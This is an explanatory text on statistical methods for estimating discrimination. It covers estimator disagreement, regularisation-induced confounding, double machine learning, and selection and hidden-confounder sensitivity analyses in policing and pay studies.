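| Estimator | March to June 2020 | July to December 2020 | January to mid-December 2021 | Mid-December 2021 to early January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | −37 | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| Outcome model | −35 | −6 | −7 | +5 |
| Four matching methods | −43 to −48 | −14 to −15 | −13 to −15 | −3 to −5 |
| Plain weighting | −36 | −4 | −6 | +4 |
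| Doubly robust | −31 | −4 | −4 | +4 |

In the first wave, all eight methods found that residents were much less likely to go to hospital. This agreement suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of estimator, but any error from unrecorded frailty would affect all eight. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean worse care, because until the end of 2021 the Basque authorities also treated patients in specially equipped nursing homes.

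The later periods show why counting votes is a poor way to combine estimators. Four of the eight votes come from matching methods that are variations on one idea, and another comes from the raw gap, which adjusts for nothing. The outcome model's interval for the second period, −6.0 to −5.8, is about a twentieth as wide as the raw gap's, probably because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted model.

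More importantly, the methods estimate effects on different people. The matching methods compare residents with similar non-residents, so they come close to estimating the effect on residents. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator average over everyone, and most people who tested positive after the first wave lived at home. Inouzhe and colleagues suggest that living in a nursing home may have made little difference to younger and healthier people but a large difference to the old and frail, in which case both −15 and −4 could be correct.

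Trimming also changed the results. Two of the matching methods kept every resident and estimated the effect on deaths in the first wave at 18 and 19 points. The other two could discard up to 60% or 75% of the residents to get closer matches, and both estimated the effect at 9 points. The closer matches may have removed confounding that the first two methods left in, or trimming may have removed the residents whom the nursing homes' situation harmed most.

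An analyst could estimate the same effect in several ways to tell whether estimates differ because of the methods or because they describe different populations. For instance, odds weights would give a weighted estimate of the effect on residents. If that estimate were about −15 points for the second half of 2020, the matching and weighting results would be consistent, and the −4 would describe a different population. If it stayed near −4, at least one of the methods would be failing.

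## What does regularisation do to the estimated effect?

Most of the estimators described so far rely on a fitted model of group membership, the outcome or both. Personnel files can contain hundreds of variables, and an analyst who doesn't know which ones confound the comparison has reason to include them all. Combinations add many more, since 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when a model has more coefficients than there are people, and its coefficients become erratic well before that point. Regularisation makes such models usable by adding a penalty that shrinks or removes coefficients, but it also biases the models, and the bias can pass into the estimated effect.

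The two most common penalties are the lasso and ridge. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients b₁, b₂, … that minimise the mean squared error. The lasso minimises

½ × mean squared error + λ Σ |bⱼ|,

and ridge regression minimises

½ × mean squared error + ½λ Σ bⱼ².

A larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. Ridge makes coefficients smaller but almost never exactly zero, while the lasso sets many to zero and so also selects variables. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts records left out of the fit. Some bias is acceptable when it improves predictions, but a penalty that suits prediction can be a poor choice for estimating one particular coefficient.

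### A penalty on the attribute itself

Suppose an analyst of the constructed hiring records regresses hiring on group membership and region. Without a penalty, the coefficient on membership is −0.15 and the coefficient on coming from the South is 0.25. Now suppose she penalises only membership. Its variance within each region is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the lasso chooses the b that minimises

½ × 0.16 × (b + 0.15)² + λ|b|.

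With a lasso penalty λ, the estimated effect is b = −(0.15 − λ/0.16) for λ up to 0.024, and zero for larger penalties. A penalty of 0.02 shrinks the estimate from −0.15 to −0.025. A ridge penalty of 0.02 shrinks it less, to −0.15 × 0.16/0.18 = −0.133.

The employer's behaviour is the same in every case, so a zero coefficient from a lasso is not evidence that he treats the groups equally. (Penalising an effect while training a decision model is different, because it changes the decisions.) The distortion is worse when covariates nearly reveal the group. If 95% of northerners and 5% of southerners were protected, the variance of group membership within each region would be 0.0475, and a penalty of 0.02 would shrink any estimated effect smaller than 42 percentage points to zero.

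### A penalty on the confounders

The obvious fix is to leave the attribute's coefficient unpenalised, but a penalty on the confounders distorts that coefficient too. With λ = 0.02, the lasso gives:

| Coefficients penalised | Membership | Region |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.150 | 0.250 |
| Membership only | −0.025 | 0.325 |
| Region only | −0.225 | 0.125 |
| Both | −0.100 | 0.200 |

Only 20% of the protected group comes from the South, compared with 80% of the others. If r is the coefficient on region, the coefficient on membership is therefore −0.30 + 0.6r whenever membership is unpenalised. Halving r brings back half of the confounding, and at λ = 0.04 the lasso drops region and returns the raw gap of −0.30. When the penalty covers both variables, it also shrinks the membership coefficient towards zero. This second bias happens to oppose the confounding and outweighs it, so the employer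 looks fairer than he is.

*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named this problem "regularization-induced confounding". Its size is easy to derive for one covariate X with standard deviation 1. Let θ > 0 be X's effect on the outcome, ρ its correlation with the attribute, and σ the attribute's standard deviation.

1. The variance of X that the attribute does not explain is 1 − ρ². The lasso therefore takes λ/(1 − ρ²) off θ, and it drops X if θ is smaller than that.
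2. Each unit missing from θ adds ρ/σ to the coefficient on the attribute.
3. If X stays in the model, the bias is therefore λρ / [σ(1 − ρ²)]. If the lasso drops X, the bias is θρ/σ.

With two groups of equal size, the bias from a retained covariate is about 0.2λ when ρ is 0.1, 1.9λ when it is 0.6 and 9.5λ when it is 0.9. The lasso is therefore more likely to drop a covariate that strongly predicts the group, and dropping it causes more bias. Dropping it makes sense for prediction, because the attribute already carries most of the covariate's information about the outcome. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns that the resulting bias can be extreme even when the analyst has measured every confounder and chosen the right form of model. The risk is greatest when confounding is strong and the effect is modest, as in many pay and hiring records.

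### A shrunken propensity model

Regularising the propensity model also biases weighting. A lasso logistic regression of membership on region minimises the average log loss plus λ|b|, and each 0.01 increase in λ moves both propensity scores 0.02 closer to 0.5. At λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.7 in the North and 0.3 in the South, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Normalised weighting then gives hiring rates of 0.374 and 0.589, an effect of −0.216 instead of −0.15. At λ = 0.15, both scores are 0.5 and weighting gives the raw gap of −0.30.

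An analyst can see this distortion before looking at outcomes, unlike the distortions in the outcome model. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, northerners still make up 63% of the weighted protected group and 37% of the weighted others. Shrinking the scores has the benefit of reducing the largest weights, much as capping does. An analyst who accepts the bias in exchange for more stable weights should at least report the remaining imbalance.

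### Selecting covariates twice

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, use the lasso only to choose covariates:

1. Run a lasso of the attribute on all the covariates, and note which ones it keeps.
2. Run a lasso of the outcome on all the covariates, leaving the attribute out, and note which ones it keeps.
3. Regress the outcome on the attribute and every covariate from either list, with no penalty.

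The first step catches covariates that strongly predict the group, and the third removes the shrinkage. Suppose the employer had only 500 applicants, in the same proportions as before, and region were one of 100 candidate covariates. For a covariate with a standard deviation of 1, a basic formula that Belloni and colleagues give for the penalty amounts to

λ = 1.1 × (standard deviation of the noise) × √(2 log(2p/0.05) / n),

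where n is the number of people and p the number of covariates. Scaled to region, this gives about 0.047 for the hiring model. That is above 0.04, so a single lasso of hiring on the covariates, with membership in the model and unpenalised, would drop region and report −0.30. In the first step of double selection, region would survive any penalty below 0.15, and the formula gives 0.040. The final regression therefore includes region and returns −0.15.

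Belloni and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data sets with 100 observations, 200 covariates and a true effect of 0.5. Selecting covariates from the outcome model alone could produce ten times as much bias as double selection. Tests based on it at the 5% level rejected the true effect so often that the graphs cut off the rejection rate at 50%. The estimates from outcome-only selection also formed two clusters instead of a bell curve, as one would expect if the lasso kept a confounder in some samples and dropped it in others. Double selection performed about as well as an ideal estimator given the covariates' true coefficients.

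A larger sample doesn't make single selection reliable. The *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) to the paper shows that the lasso will almost certainly miss a coefficient smaller than some multiple of √(log n / n). The resulting bias can be of the same order, while the standard error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√n, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

Double selection relies on sparsity, meaning that a small number of covariates, s, is enough to approximate each model. Formally, s² log²(max(p, n))/n must approach zero, so s must be small compared with √n / log(max(p, n)). With n = 10,000 people and p ≤ n covariates, that ratio is about 11. Because the condition concerns a limit, it sets no exact cut-off, but it suggests a handful of important covariates rather than dozens.

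The method can also fail when sparsity holds. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, show that double selection can leave substantial bias even in large samples with more people than covariates, because both lassos can miss the same confounder. For 500 people and 100 covariates, the penalty formula gives a threshold of about 0.2 when every variable has a standard deviation of 1. Both lassos can miss a confounder whose links to the attribute and the outcome are each just under 0.2, and omitting it causes a bias of about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or roughly one standard error. Five such confounders acting in the same direction would shift the estimate by more than four standard errors. Wüthrich and Zhu compare lasso-based methods with newer forms of ordinary regression that are designed for many covariates and avoid selection.

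### Double machine learning

The fitted models will be somewhat wrong. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, uses two techniques to limit how much the models' errors affect the estimated effect.

The first is an orthogonal score, a formula for the effect that barely changes when the models inside it are slightly wrong. Formally, let η stand for the true models and η̂ for the fitted ones. If one moves a fraction c of the way from η to η̂, the derivative of the formula's expected value with respect to c must be zero at c = 0. The doubly robust estimator of the average causal effect meets this requirement because its error is a product of the two models' errors. The hiring example shows the advantage:

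| Scores, North and South | Share of the regional hiring gaps kept by the outcome model | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 50% | −0.216 | −0.225 | −0.187 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | −0.186 | −0.188 | −0.161 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 100% | −0.150 | −0.150 | −0.150 |

Halving the errors in both models roughly halves the bias of the weighting estimate and the outcome-model estimate. The bias of the doubly robust estimate falls by more than two thirds, from 0.037 to 0.011.

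The second ingredient is cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting in which every record takes a turn in the part left out:

1. Divide the records into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, fit the models of group membership and the outcome on the other four.
3. Use those models to calculate the doubly robust term for each person in the part left out.
4. Average the terms over everyone to get the effect, and divide their standard deviation by √n to get its standard error.

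Each model's typical error must usually shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 people. With the lasso, this means that s must be small compared with √n / log p in both models. Moosavi, Gorbach and de Luna (2025), in *Valid causal inference with unobserved confounding in high-dimensional settings*, state a looser requirement, in which the product of the two errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). If the error in the model of pay shrinks slowly, a faster-shrinking error in the model of group membership can then compensate.

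These results still assume that both models approach the truth. Avagyan and Vansteelandt (2017), in *Honest data-adaptive inference for the average treatment effect*, relax this assumption. They choose each penalised model's coefficients to make the doubly robust formula insensitive to errors in the other model's coefficients. Given sparsity, the resulting confidence intervals remain valid when either model has the wrong form, but not when both do.

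A formula can be doubly robust without being orthogonal, and this matters for studies of pay. Economists often split a pay gap into a part that workers' characteristics explain and an unexplained part. This requires a reference wage, the amount each person would earn if employers valued everyone's characteristics in the same way. The reference can be men's pay or, based on a proposal by David Neumark, the average pay of all men and women with the same characteristics. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* proves that the usual formula, with a separate pay model for each sex, is orthogonal when the reference is men's pay but generally not when it is the pooled average. A formula with one pooled pay model is orthogonal for the pooled average but generally not for men's pay. In simulations with up to 8,000 people, estimates from the wrong formula for the chosen reference approached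 the truth more slowly than their confidence intervals narrowed, so the intervals missed the truth increasingly often as samples grew.

Neumark's reference also shrinks the measured gap, even without a regularisation penalty. If the effect is the same for everyone, the unexplained part equals the effect multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the covariates explain. In the hiring example, R² is 0.36, so the unexplained gap is −0.096 instead of −0.15. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* gives the deliberately silly example of adding hair length to the covariates, which would push the unexplained gap towards zero because hair length predicts sex, even though it has no bearing on pay. This mistake is easy to make with flexible models and many covariates, so the paper recommends reporting R² whenever an analyst uses Neumark's reference.

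### Relying on only one sparse model

Sparsity in both models is a strong assumption for data on discrimination. Race and sex are related to many variables in a person's file, most of them weakly, whereas a doctor may choose a treatment based on a few symptoms. A sparse model of group membership is therefore often less plausible than a sparse model of the outcome, at least if the employer decides on a few criteria.

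Residual balancing, which Athey, Imbens and Wager proposed in 2018, suits that situation. The analyst first fits a lasso model of the outcome in each group. She then looks for weights, none of them too large, that bring each group's average of every covariate close to the average for everyone. She uses these weights to average the outcome model's prediction errors and adds the result to the average prediction. The remaining bias is at most the largest imbalance in any covariate multiplied by the total error in the coefficients, so it is small if both are. The method needs no sparse model of group membership but, according to *Debiased Inverse Propensity Score Weighting for Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Wang and Shah, 2023), it does need a linear outcome model in which s is small compared with √n / log p.

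Wang and Shah's own method makes the opposite trade. It requires the propensity score to follow a logistic regression with s small compared with √n / log p, but the outcome can depend on the covariates in any way at all. The idea is to subtract a number μ from each person's outcome before weighting:

average of A(Y − μ)/ê(Z) − (1 − A)(Y − μ)/(1 − ê(Z)).

If the scores were exactly right, any μ that did not depend on the person's own group would cancel out on average. The analyst is therefore free to choose μ so that it offsets the error in the scores. The steps are:

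1. Estimate the propensity scores with a lasso logistic regression.
2. Multiply each protected person's outcome by (1 − ê)/ê and everyone else's by ê/(1 − ê).
3. Choose values of μ so that the differences between these rescaled outcomes and μ are almost uncorrelated with every covariate. To keep μ independent of a person's own group, calculate the target correlations from a separate part of the data.
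4. Subtract μ and apply the weights.

In the hiring example with the shrunken scores of 0.7 and 0.3, step 3 gives a μ of about 0.29 for northerners and 0.47 for southerners. Plain weighting with those scores gives an estimate of −0.195. Subtracting μ changes the estimate to −0.151, even with the same incorrect scores.

Wang and Shah compared the methods on simulated data with 100 people, 400 covariates and outcomes that depended on 50 of them. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect when neighbouring covariates were strongly correlated:

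| Covariates that predict the group | Doubly robust with lasso | Residual balancing | Debiased weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 2% | 28% | 76% |
| 50 | 0% | 11% | 46% |

Debiased weighting did best, partly because its intervals were wider (2.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones in the first row). The set-up also disadvantages the other two methods, since both rely on a sparse outcome model. But the bottom row is a concern for all three methods, because groups defined by race or sex could realistically differ in 50 small ways. Coverage was higher when the covariates came from real gene-expression data. With 50 predictors, it was 80% for debiased weighting but still only 10% for the doubly robust estimator.

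### Letting the outcome choose the propensity model

An ordinary lasso for the propensity score keeps covariates that predict the group, including variables like hair length, which remove no confounding and make the weights more extreme. The outcome-adaptive lasso, which Shortreed and Ertefaie introduced in 2017, first regresses the outcome on the attribute and all the covariates. It then fits the propensity model, penalising each covariate more heavily the closer its coefficient in that regression was to zero.

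Its guarantee is the "oracle property", which means that in large enough samples it selects the right covariates and estimates their coefficients as well as if the analyst had known from the start which covariates to include. The standard argument for this property holds the number of covariates fixed as the sample grows, so it is less reassuring when there are nearly as many covariates as people. It also offers little assurance about confounders with very small effects on the outcome.

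Hongo, Ando and colleagues (2024) tried the method with several outcome models in *A comparative study of augmented inverse propensity weighted estimators*. They simulated 200 people with 80 covariates, two of which were strong confounders, and set the true effect to 0.5. All the estimates below are doubly robust. SCAD is a penalty that barely shrinks large coefficients.

| Propensity model | Outcome model | Bias | Standard error |
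|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Lasso | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | Lasso | 0.054 | 0.184 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | SCAD | 0.006 | 0.180 |
| Right covariates, no penalty | Right covariates, no penalty | −0.005 | 0.173 |

The ordinary lasso's estimate was off by about a third of the true effect. It selected the confounders almost every time, so the bias came from shrinking the coefficients of the selected covariates. Refitting both models without a penalty removed most of that bias from the typical estimate, but sometimes produced absurdly large values because the propensity model still contained covariates that predicted the group but not the outcome.

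The choice mattered far less in a real data set of 5,734 intensive-care patients with 68 covariates. Nine doubly robust estimates of a heart procedure's effect on the logarithm of length of stay fell between 0.119 and 0.130, compared with a raw gap of 0.213. With that many people per covariate, an analyst can focus less on the penalty and more on choosing the right covariates.

### Recent studies of pay

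*Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) applies cross-fitting to Japanese administrative records of the wages people say they want. It combines predictions from the lasso, ordinary regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Men's desired wages exceeded women's by 17.6 percentage points before adjustment and by 14.8 after balancing the covariates. Cross-fitting protects the adjusted estimate against errors in the fitted models, but the estimate still does not measure what employers do. Women may ask for less because they expect employers to offer them less. If so, the desired wage is partly a result of discrimination.

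*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) estimates the gender wage gap in American census data with a random forest that learns the weights directly instead of dividing by an estimated propensity score. The estimated gap was about 3 percentage points larger than the one from standard double machine learning, which ignored employed people who had not reported their wages. The gap was larger among workers with a high school education than among college graduates.

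## What if the records are selected or a confounder is missing?

Weights and penalties cannot adjust for an unrecorded variable or add people missing from the data. Research on police use of force has both problems, because officers act on impressions that forms don't record, and police records leave out everyone officers saw but did not stop.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, Fryer (2016) analysed about five million stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013 under the Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Officers used some force on 15.3% of the white people they stopped, and were more than 50% more likely to use it on Black and Hispanic people. Adjusting for age, sex, time of day and the civilian's behaviour barely changed this gap. Comparing stops within the same precinct and year reduced it far more, to an odds ratio of 1.18 for Black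 people and 1.12 for Hispanic people. If a white person has a 15.3% chance of experiencing force, an odds ratio of 1.18 implies a 17.5% chance for a comparable Black person.

The remaining gap was small but statistically significant. Fryer's better-known finding of no racial difference is about shootings. In Houston, after adjustment, police were 27% less likely to shoot at Black people than at people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

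Fryer knew that biased stops could distort these results and tried to measure the bias, but the answer depended on the benchmark. New York police stopped Black people about four times as often as white people relative to the number of young men in each precinct. The ratio was 1.43 relative to arrests for ten types of crime, 1.03 relative to arrests for six felonies, and 0.55 relative to arrests for robbery. Arrests are a doubtful benchmark because they too may reflect police bias, and Fryer left the problem unsolved.

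### Stops that happen only to minorities

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, replied that if officers discriminate in whom they stop, the usual comparison understates discrimination in force. They divide encounters, meaning occasions when an officer sees a civilian, into four types according to what the officer would do:

| Type of encounter | Stop a minority civilian? | Stop a white civilian? | Who appears in the records |
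|---|---|---|---|
| Always-stop | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Minority-only stop | Yes | No | Minority civilians |
| White-only stop | No | Yes | White civilians |
| Never-stop | No | No | Nobody |

An always-stop encounter might be an assault in progress, and a minority-only stop might follow what officers call a "furtive movement". Recorded stops of minority civilians include both types. If white-only stops are negligible, recorded stops of white civilians are all always-stop encounters, so they tend to involve more serious situations than recorded stops of minority civilians.

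In a hypothetical example, officers see 200 minority and 200 white civilians, with half of each group in serious situations and half in minor ones. The officers stop everyone in a serious situation but only minority civilians in minor ones.

| Situation | Minority civilians stopped | Force used on them | White civilians stopped | Force used on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
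| Minor | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All recorded stops | 200 | 50 (25%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

In the records, these officers appear harsher on white people, by 15 percentage points. But if the 200 minority civilians had been white, officers would have used force on 40 of them instead of 50, so being a minority raised their risk by 5 points. The comparison is misleading because race affects who is in the records, which makes being in the records a collider if anything unrecorded affects both stops and force.

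Recording the seriousness of each situation would not solve the problem, because the gap is zero among serious stops and the minor stops include no white people to compare with.

Knox and colleagues' correction follows from asking what would have happened to the recorded minority civilians had they been white. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of force in recorded stops of minority and white civilians, and let ρ be the share of the minority stops that officers made only because the civilian was a minority. Had these civilians been white, officers would not have stopped that share and so would not have used force on them. They would have stopped the rest and used force at the rate p₀. The effect on recorded minority civilians is therefore

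p₁ − (1 − ρ)p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + ρp₀.

In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the formula gives −0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.05.

The formula assumes that officers record every stop in which they use force and that, given the recorded context, they meet minority and white civilians in equally serious situations. It also assumes that white-only stops do not occur. Such a stop could happen if an officer suspected a white person of buying drugs because they looked out of place in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Dropping all stops for suspected drug transactions made little difference to Knox and colleagues' results.

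Knox and colleagues could not calculate ρ from the records of stops, so they took it from other research. An earlier study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implied that different arrest rates could not explain 32% of New York's stops of Black people. Goel, Rao and Shroff compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, and found rates of 3.8% for white people and 2.5% for similar Black people. If stops that officers would make regardless of race turn up evidence 3.8% of the time for both groups, and the extra stops of Black people never do, then 2.5 = (1 − ρ) × 3.8 and ρ is 0.34. If some of the extra stops do turn up evidence, ρ must be higher.

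Officers used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these data. The usual comparison implies that 10% of those uses would not have happened if the person had been white, and the corrected figure is 39%. In the usual comparison, the white rate is 90% of the minority rate, so a ρ of 0.32 adds 0.32 × 90%, or about 29 percentage points. Almost three quarters of the 39% therefore comes from the assumed value of ρ, and each additional 0.1 in ρ would add another 9 points.

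The correction can also show a clear effect where there appeared to be no discrimination. In the usual comparison, police pushed Hispanic people against a wall 2.4 more times per 1,000 stops than white people, a difference that is not statistically significant. The corrected figure is at least 22, as an *Erratum* (2020) to the article clarified. A later *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that the published estimates for Black people in the same table used a ρ of 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32, which changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

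Researchers would not need ρ if they knew how many people of each group officers encountered. They could multiply each group's rate of force by the share of its encounters that led to a stop, then subtract one result from the other. In the invented example this gives 0.25 × 1 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.05, the effect over all encounters. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras, which photograph every passing car, and matching licence plates to police records.

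### Can the later decision be studied alone?

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about selected records. They argue that researchers can often study discrimination in a decision made after the selection if they are precise about when the treatment happens. In a study of charging decisions, for instance, the treatment could be the race a prosecutor perceives when reading the file of someone already arrested. The arrest, which selects the records, then comes before the treatment, and the study does not try to measure any discrimination by the arresting officers.

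This approach needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among people in the records with the same recorded traits, race must be unrelated to how the decision-maker would respond to them under either perceived race. Gaebler and colleagues think this may hold approximately in some settings. Responding to an earlier version of their paper, Knox and colleagues objected in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition holds only when different biases happen to cancel exactly.

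The objection is more persuasive for police than for prosecutors. An officer's sense of threat can lead to both a stop and the use of force, and it rarely appears on a form. A prosecutor works largely from a file, and a researcher may be able to obtain most of its contents. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, a researcher who can see the evidence can compare cases of equal strength. If the data omit that evidence, prosecutors who dismiss weak cases will seem lenient towards Black people.

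### Varying two assumptions at once

Knox and colleagues assume that officers in the same recorded context are equally likely to meet a minority civilian. The assumption can fail even if no officer discriminates in using force. Suppose two officers share a beat and make the same number of stops. One uses force in 30% of stops and the other in 10%, whatever the civilian's race. If 60% of the first officer's stops and 40% of the second's involve minorities, the combined rate of force is 22% for minorities and 18% for white people.

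*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) therefore varies two assumptions together. The researchers first choose a level of discrimination in stops and add the missing encounters with white people to the data. They know that officers used no force in these encounters, because they didn't stop the person, but they don't know how many there were.

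Their smallest example has one recorded stop of a minority civilian and one of a white civilian, and police used force in both. The recorded gap in force rates is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding two unrecorded encounters with white civilians, both without force, lowers the white rate from 1 to 1/3, and the gap becomes 2/3.

The second step allows encounters in the same context to differ in how likely they are to involve a minority civilian. The parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest ratio allowed between the odds for any two of them. If Γ = 1, the probabilities are all equal. If Γ = 2 and one encounter has even odds of involving a minority civilian, another could have odds of two to one. For each Γ, the method finds the probabilities least favourable to the claim of discrimination and checks whether the gap would still be statistically significant.

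Leavitt and colleagues applied this to New York stops of men aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013. They excluded stops where a dispatcher had sent the officer after a particular suspect. They compared stops only within groups that matched on place, year, season, shift and other circumstances. They also matched on the individual beat where officers had recorded it, but about 80% of the beat entries were missing. The gap in force was 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.26.

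| Discrimination in stops (ρ) | Limit on Γ | Γ at which the evidence stops being significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.06 |
| 0.34 | None | 1.33 |
| 0.34 | Most extreme census areas nearby | 1.36 |
| 0.34 | More typical census areas nearby | 1.37 |

Assuming a plausible level of discrimination in stops, the estimated disparity in force is substantial, but a weak unmeasured confounder could overturn the conclusion that officers discriminate in using force. A Γ of 1.37 means that if one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian, another in the same context could have a 58% chance. An officer's preference for patrolling one side of a beat might make that much difference.

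The limits in the last two rows come from census data. An officer can choose which blocks to patrol but not who lives there, so the racial mix of nearby blocks limits how far the chances can differ. This limit is weak, since 77% of encounters were in places varied enough to allow differences of the required size. That shows only that such differences could have occurred. Census data also count residents, who may not resemble the people on the street in a business district or a subway station.

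The value of 0.34 in the table needs scrutiny because Leavitt and colleagues take it from Knox and colleagues, who define ρ differently. Knox and colleagues' ρ is the share of recorded minority stops that depended on race, whereas Leavitt and colleagues' ρ is the number of missing white encounters divided by all encounters, which gives a lower bound on the share of encounters that are of the minority-only type. In the example with two stops, Leavitt and colleagues' ρ is 2/4 = 0.5. But two of the three white encounters were of the minority-only type, so if minority encounters were similar, Knox and colleagues' ρ would be 2/3.

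The two measures diverge further when most stops involve minorities, as they did in New York. For 90 recorded minority stops and 10 white ones, a value of 0.34 implies about 5 missing white encounters in Knox and colleagues' sense, but about 52 in the new framework. The comparable value in the new framework would be roughly 0.05, and near that value the New York result is on the edge of significance for Γ between 1.06 and 1.19. A like-for-like correction might make the case for discrimination in the use of force more fragile than the headline figure of 1.33 implies.

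Losing significance doesn't mean that discrimination is absent, because most of the 95% confidence set still lies above zero when Γ is above the threshold. This is partly by construction, since a minority-only encounter can't lead to force against a white civilian and so can't contribute a negative effect.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Γ comes from Paul Rosenbaum's work on matched pairs, where the bound is easier to understand. Suppose an analyst pairs each protected applicant with someone outside the group who has the same recorded traits, and finds 100 pairs in which the employer hired exactly one of the two. In 65 of these pairs, the employer rejected the protected applicant. If group membership has no effect and there is no hidden confounding, each member of a pair is equally likely to be the one rejected, and the probability that the protected applicant is rejected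 in 65 or more pairs is about 0.002.

Hidden traits might change the odds of being in the protected group by a factor of up to Γ. The chance that the rejected person is the protected one could then be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), even if membership has no effect. At Γ = 1.25 that chance is 0.556, and the probability of such a split rises to about 0.04. At Γ = 1.3 the probability is slightly above 0.05. With more pairs and the same split, it would take a larger Γ to pass 0.05, but never one above 65/35, or 1.86, because at that value hidden traits alone could produce a 65–35 split on average.

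In regression, omitting a confounder biases the attribute's estimated effect by the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by its association with the attribute. This is why dropping region from the hiring model brought back the raw gap.

The same calculation can be applied to a confounder that nobody recorded. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), whose method Strezhnev (2026) explains in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, express its strength as two shares. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains, and R²_A the share of the remaining variation in the attribute. "Remaining" means after accounting for the recorded covariates and, for the outcome, the attribute as well. The size of the bias is

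√[R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)] × (remaining standard deviation of Y) / (remaining standard deviation of A).

They summarise an estimate with its robustness value, which is how large both shares would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimate to zero:

½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Here f² = R²/(1 − R²), and R² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the attribute explains. For the hiring records, R² is about 0.016 and the robustness value is about 0.12. An unrecorded confounder would need to explain 12% of the remaining variation in both hiring and group membership to account for the whole effect. If it explained all of the remaining variation in hiring, it would need to explain only 1.6% of the variation in membership.

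Whether 12% is a lot depends on what the confounder might be. Region is the only recorded example. It explains 36% of the variation in group membership and, given membership, 4.4% of the variation in hiring. A second confounder with those same shares of the remaining variation could shift the estimate by

√(0.044 × 0.36/0.64) × 0.466/0.4 ≈ 0.18,

which is more than the estimated effect of 0.15. Anyone who suspects that schooling matters as much as region should therefore doubt that the employer treats the groups differently.

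*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a rougher check for readers who don't have the data. They take the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect and ask whether unrecorded differences could produce a gap of that size. For the hiring records, the interval runs from −0.23 to −0.07, so there would be no statistical evidence of an effect if unrecorded traits made protected applicants 7 points less likely to get a job. Khademi and colleagues' weighted odds ratio for arrests in New York has a lower limit of 1.03, so a 3% difference in the odds would be enough to remove the evidence there.

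A large estimate isn't always safer than a small one, because its safety depends on its size relative to the biases that the known facts make plausible. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 to 220 days. The researchers had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and later randomised trials found no effect. The link between smoking and lung cancer, however, held up against a similar objection. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues showed that a gene could explain the link only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

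*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can help distinguish hidden confounding from selection, but it needs a randomised trial on a comparable population. For job callbacks, a résumé experiment might serve as that trial. No similar experiment exists for police stops, so researchers have to consider both hidden confounding and selection.

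### Auditing when need is only partly recorded

Sensitivity analysis also works for fairness measures other than an average effect. Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) start with a predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness under one causal model and calculate how far it could violate that criterion if the model omits a confounder. Rambachan and Coston (2022) bound several causal fairness measures by limiting how much average potential outcomes can differ between people with the same recorded traits.

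*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a scarce treatment reaches people who need it at equal rates across groups. It counts people as needing the treatment if they would suffer a bad outcome, such as death, without it. Once a doctor has treated a patient, nobody can observe whether that patient needed the treatment, and doctors may have decided whom to treat using signs of need that the records lack.

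One solution is to estimate how many patients need a treatment from records that predate it. Suppose those records show that 90 of 100 similar patients would die untreated, and doctors now treat 50 of 100. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients who needed treatment received it. Their treatment rate is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever information the doctors used.

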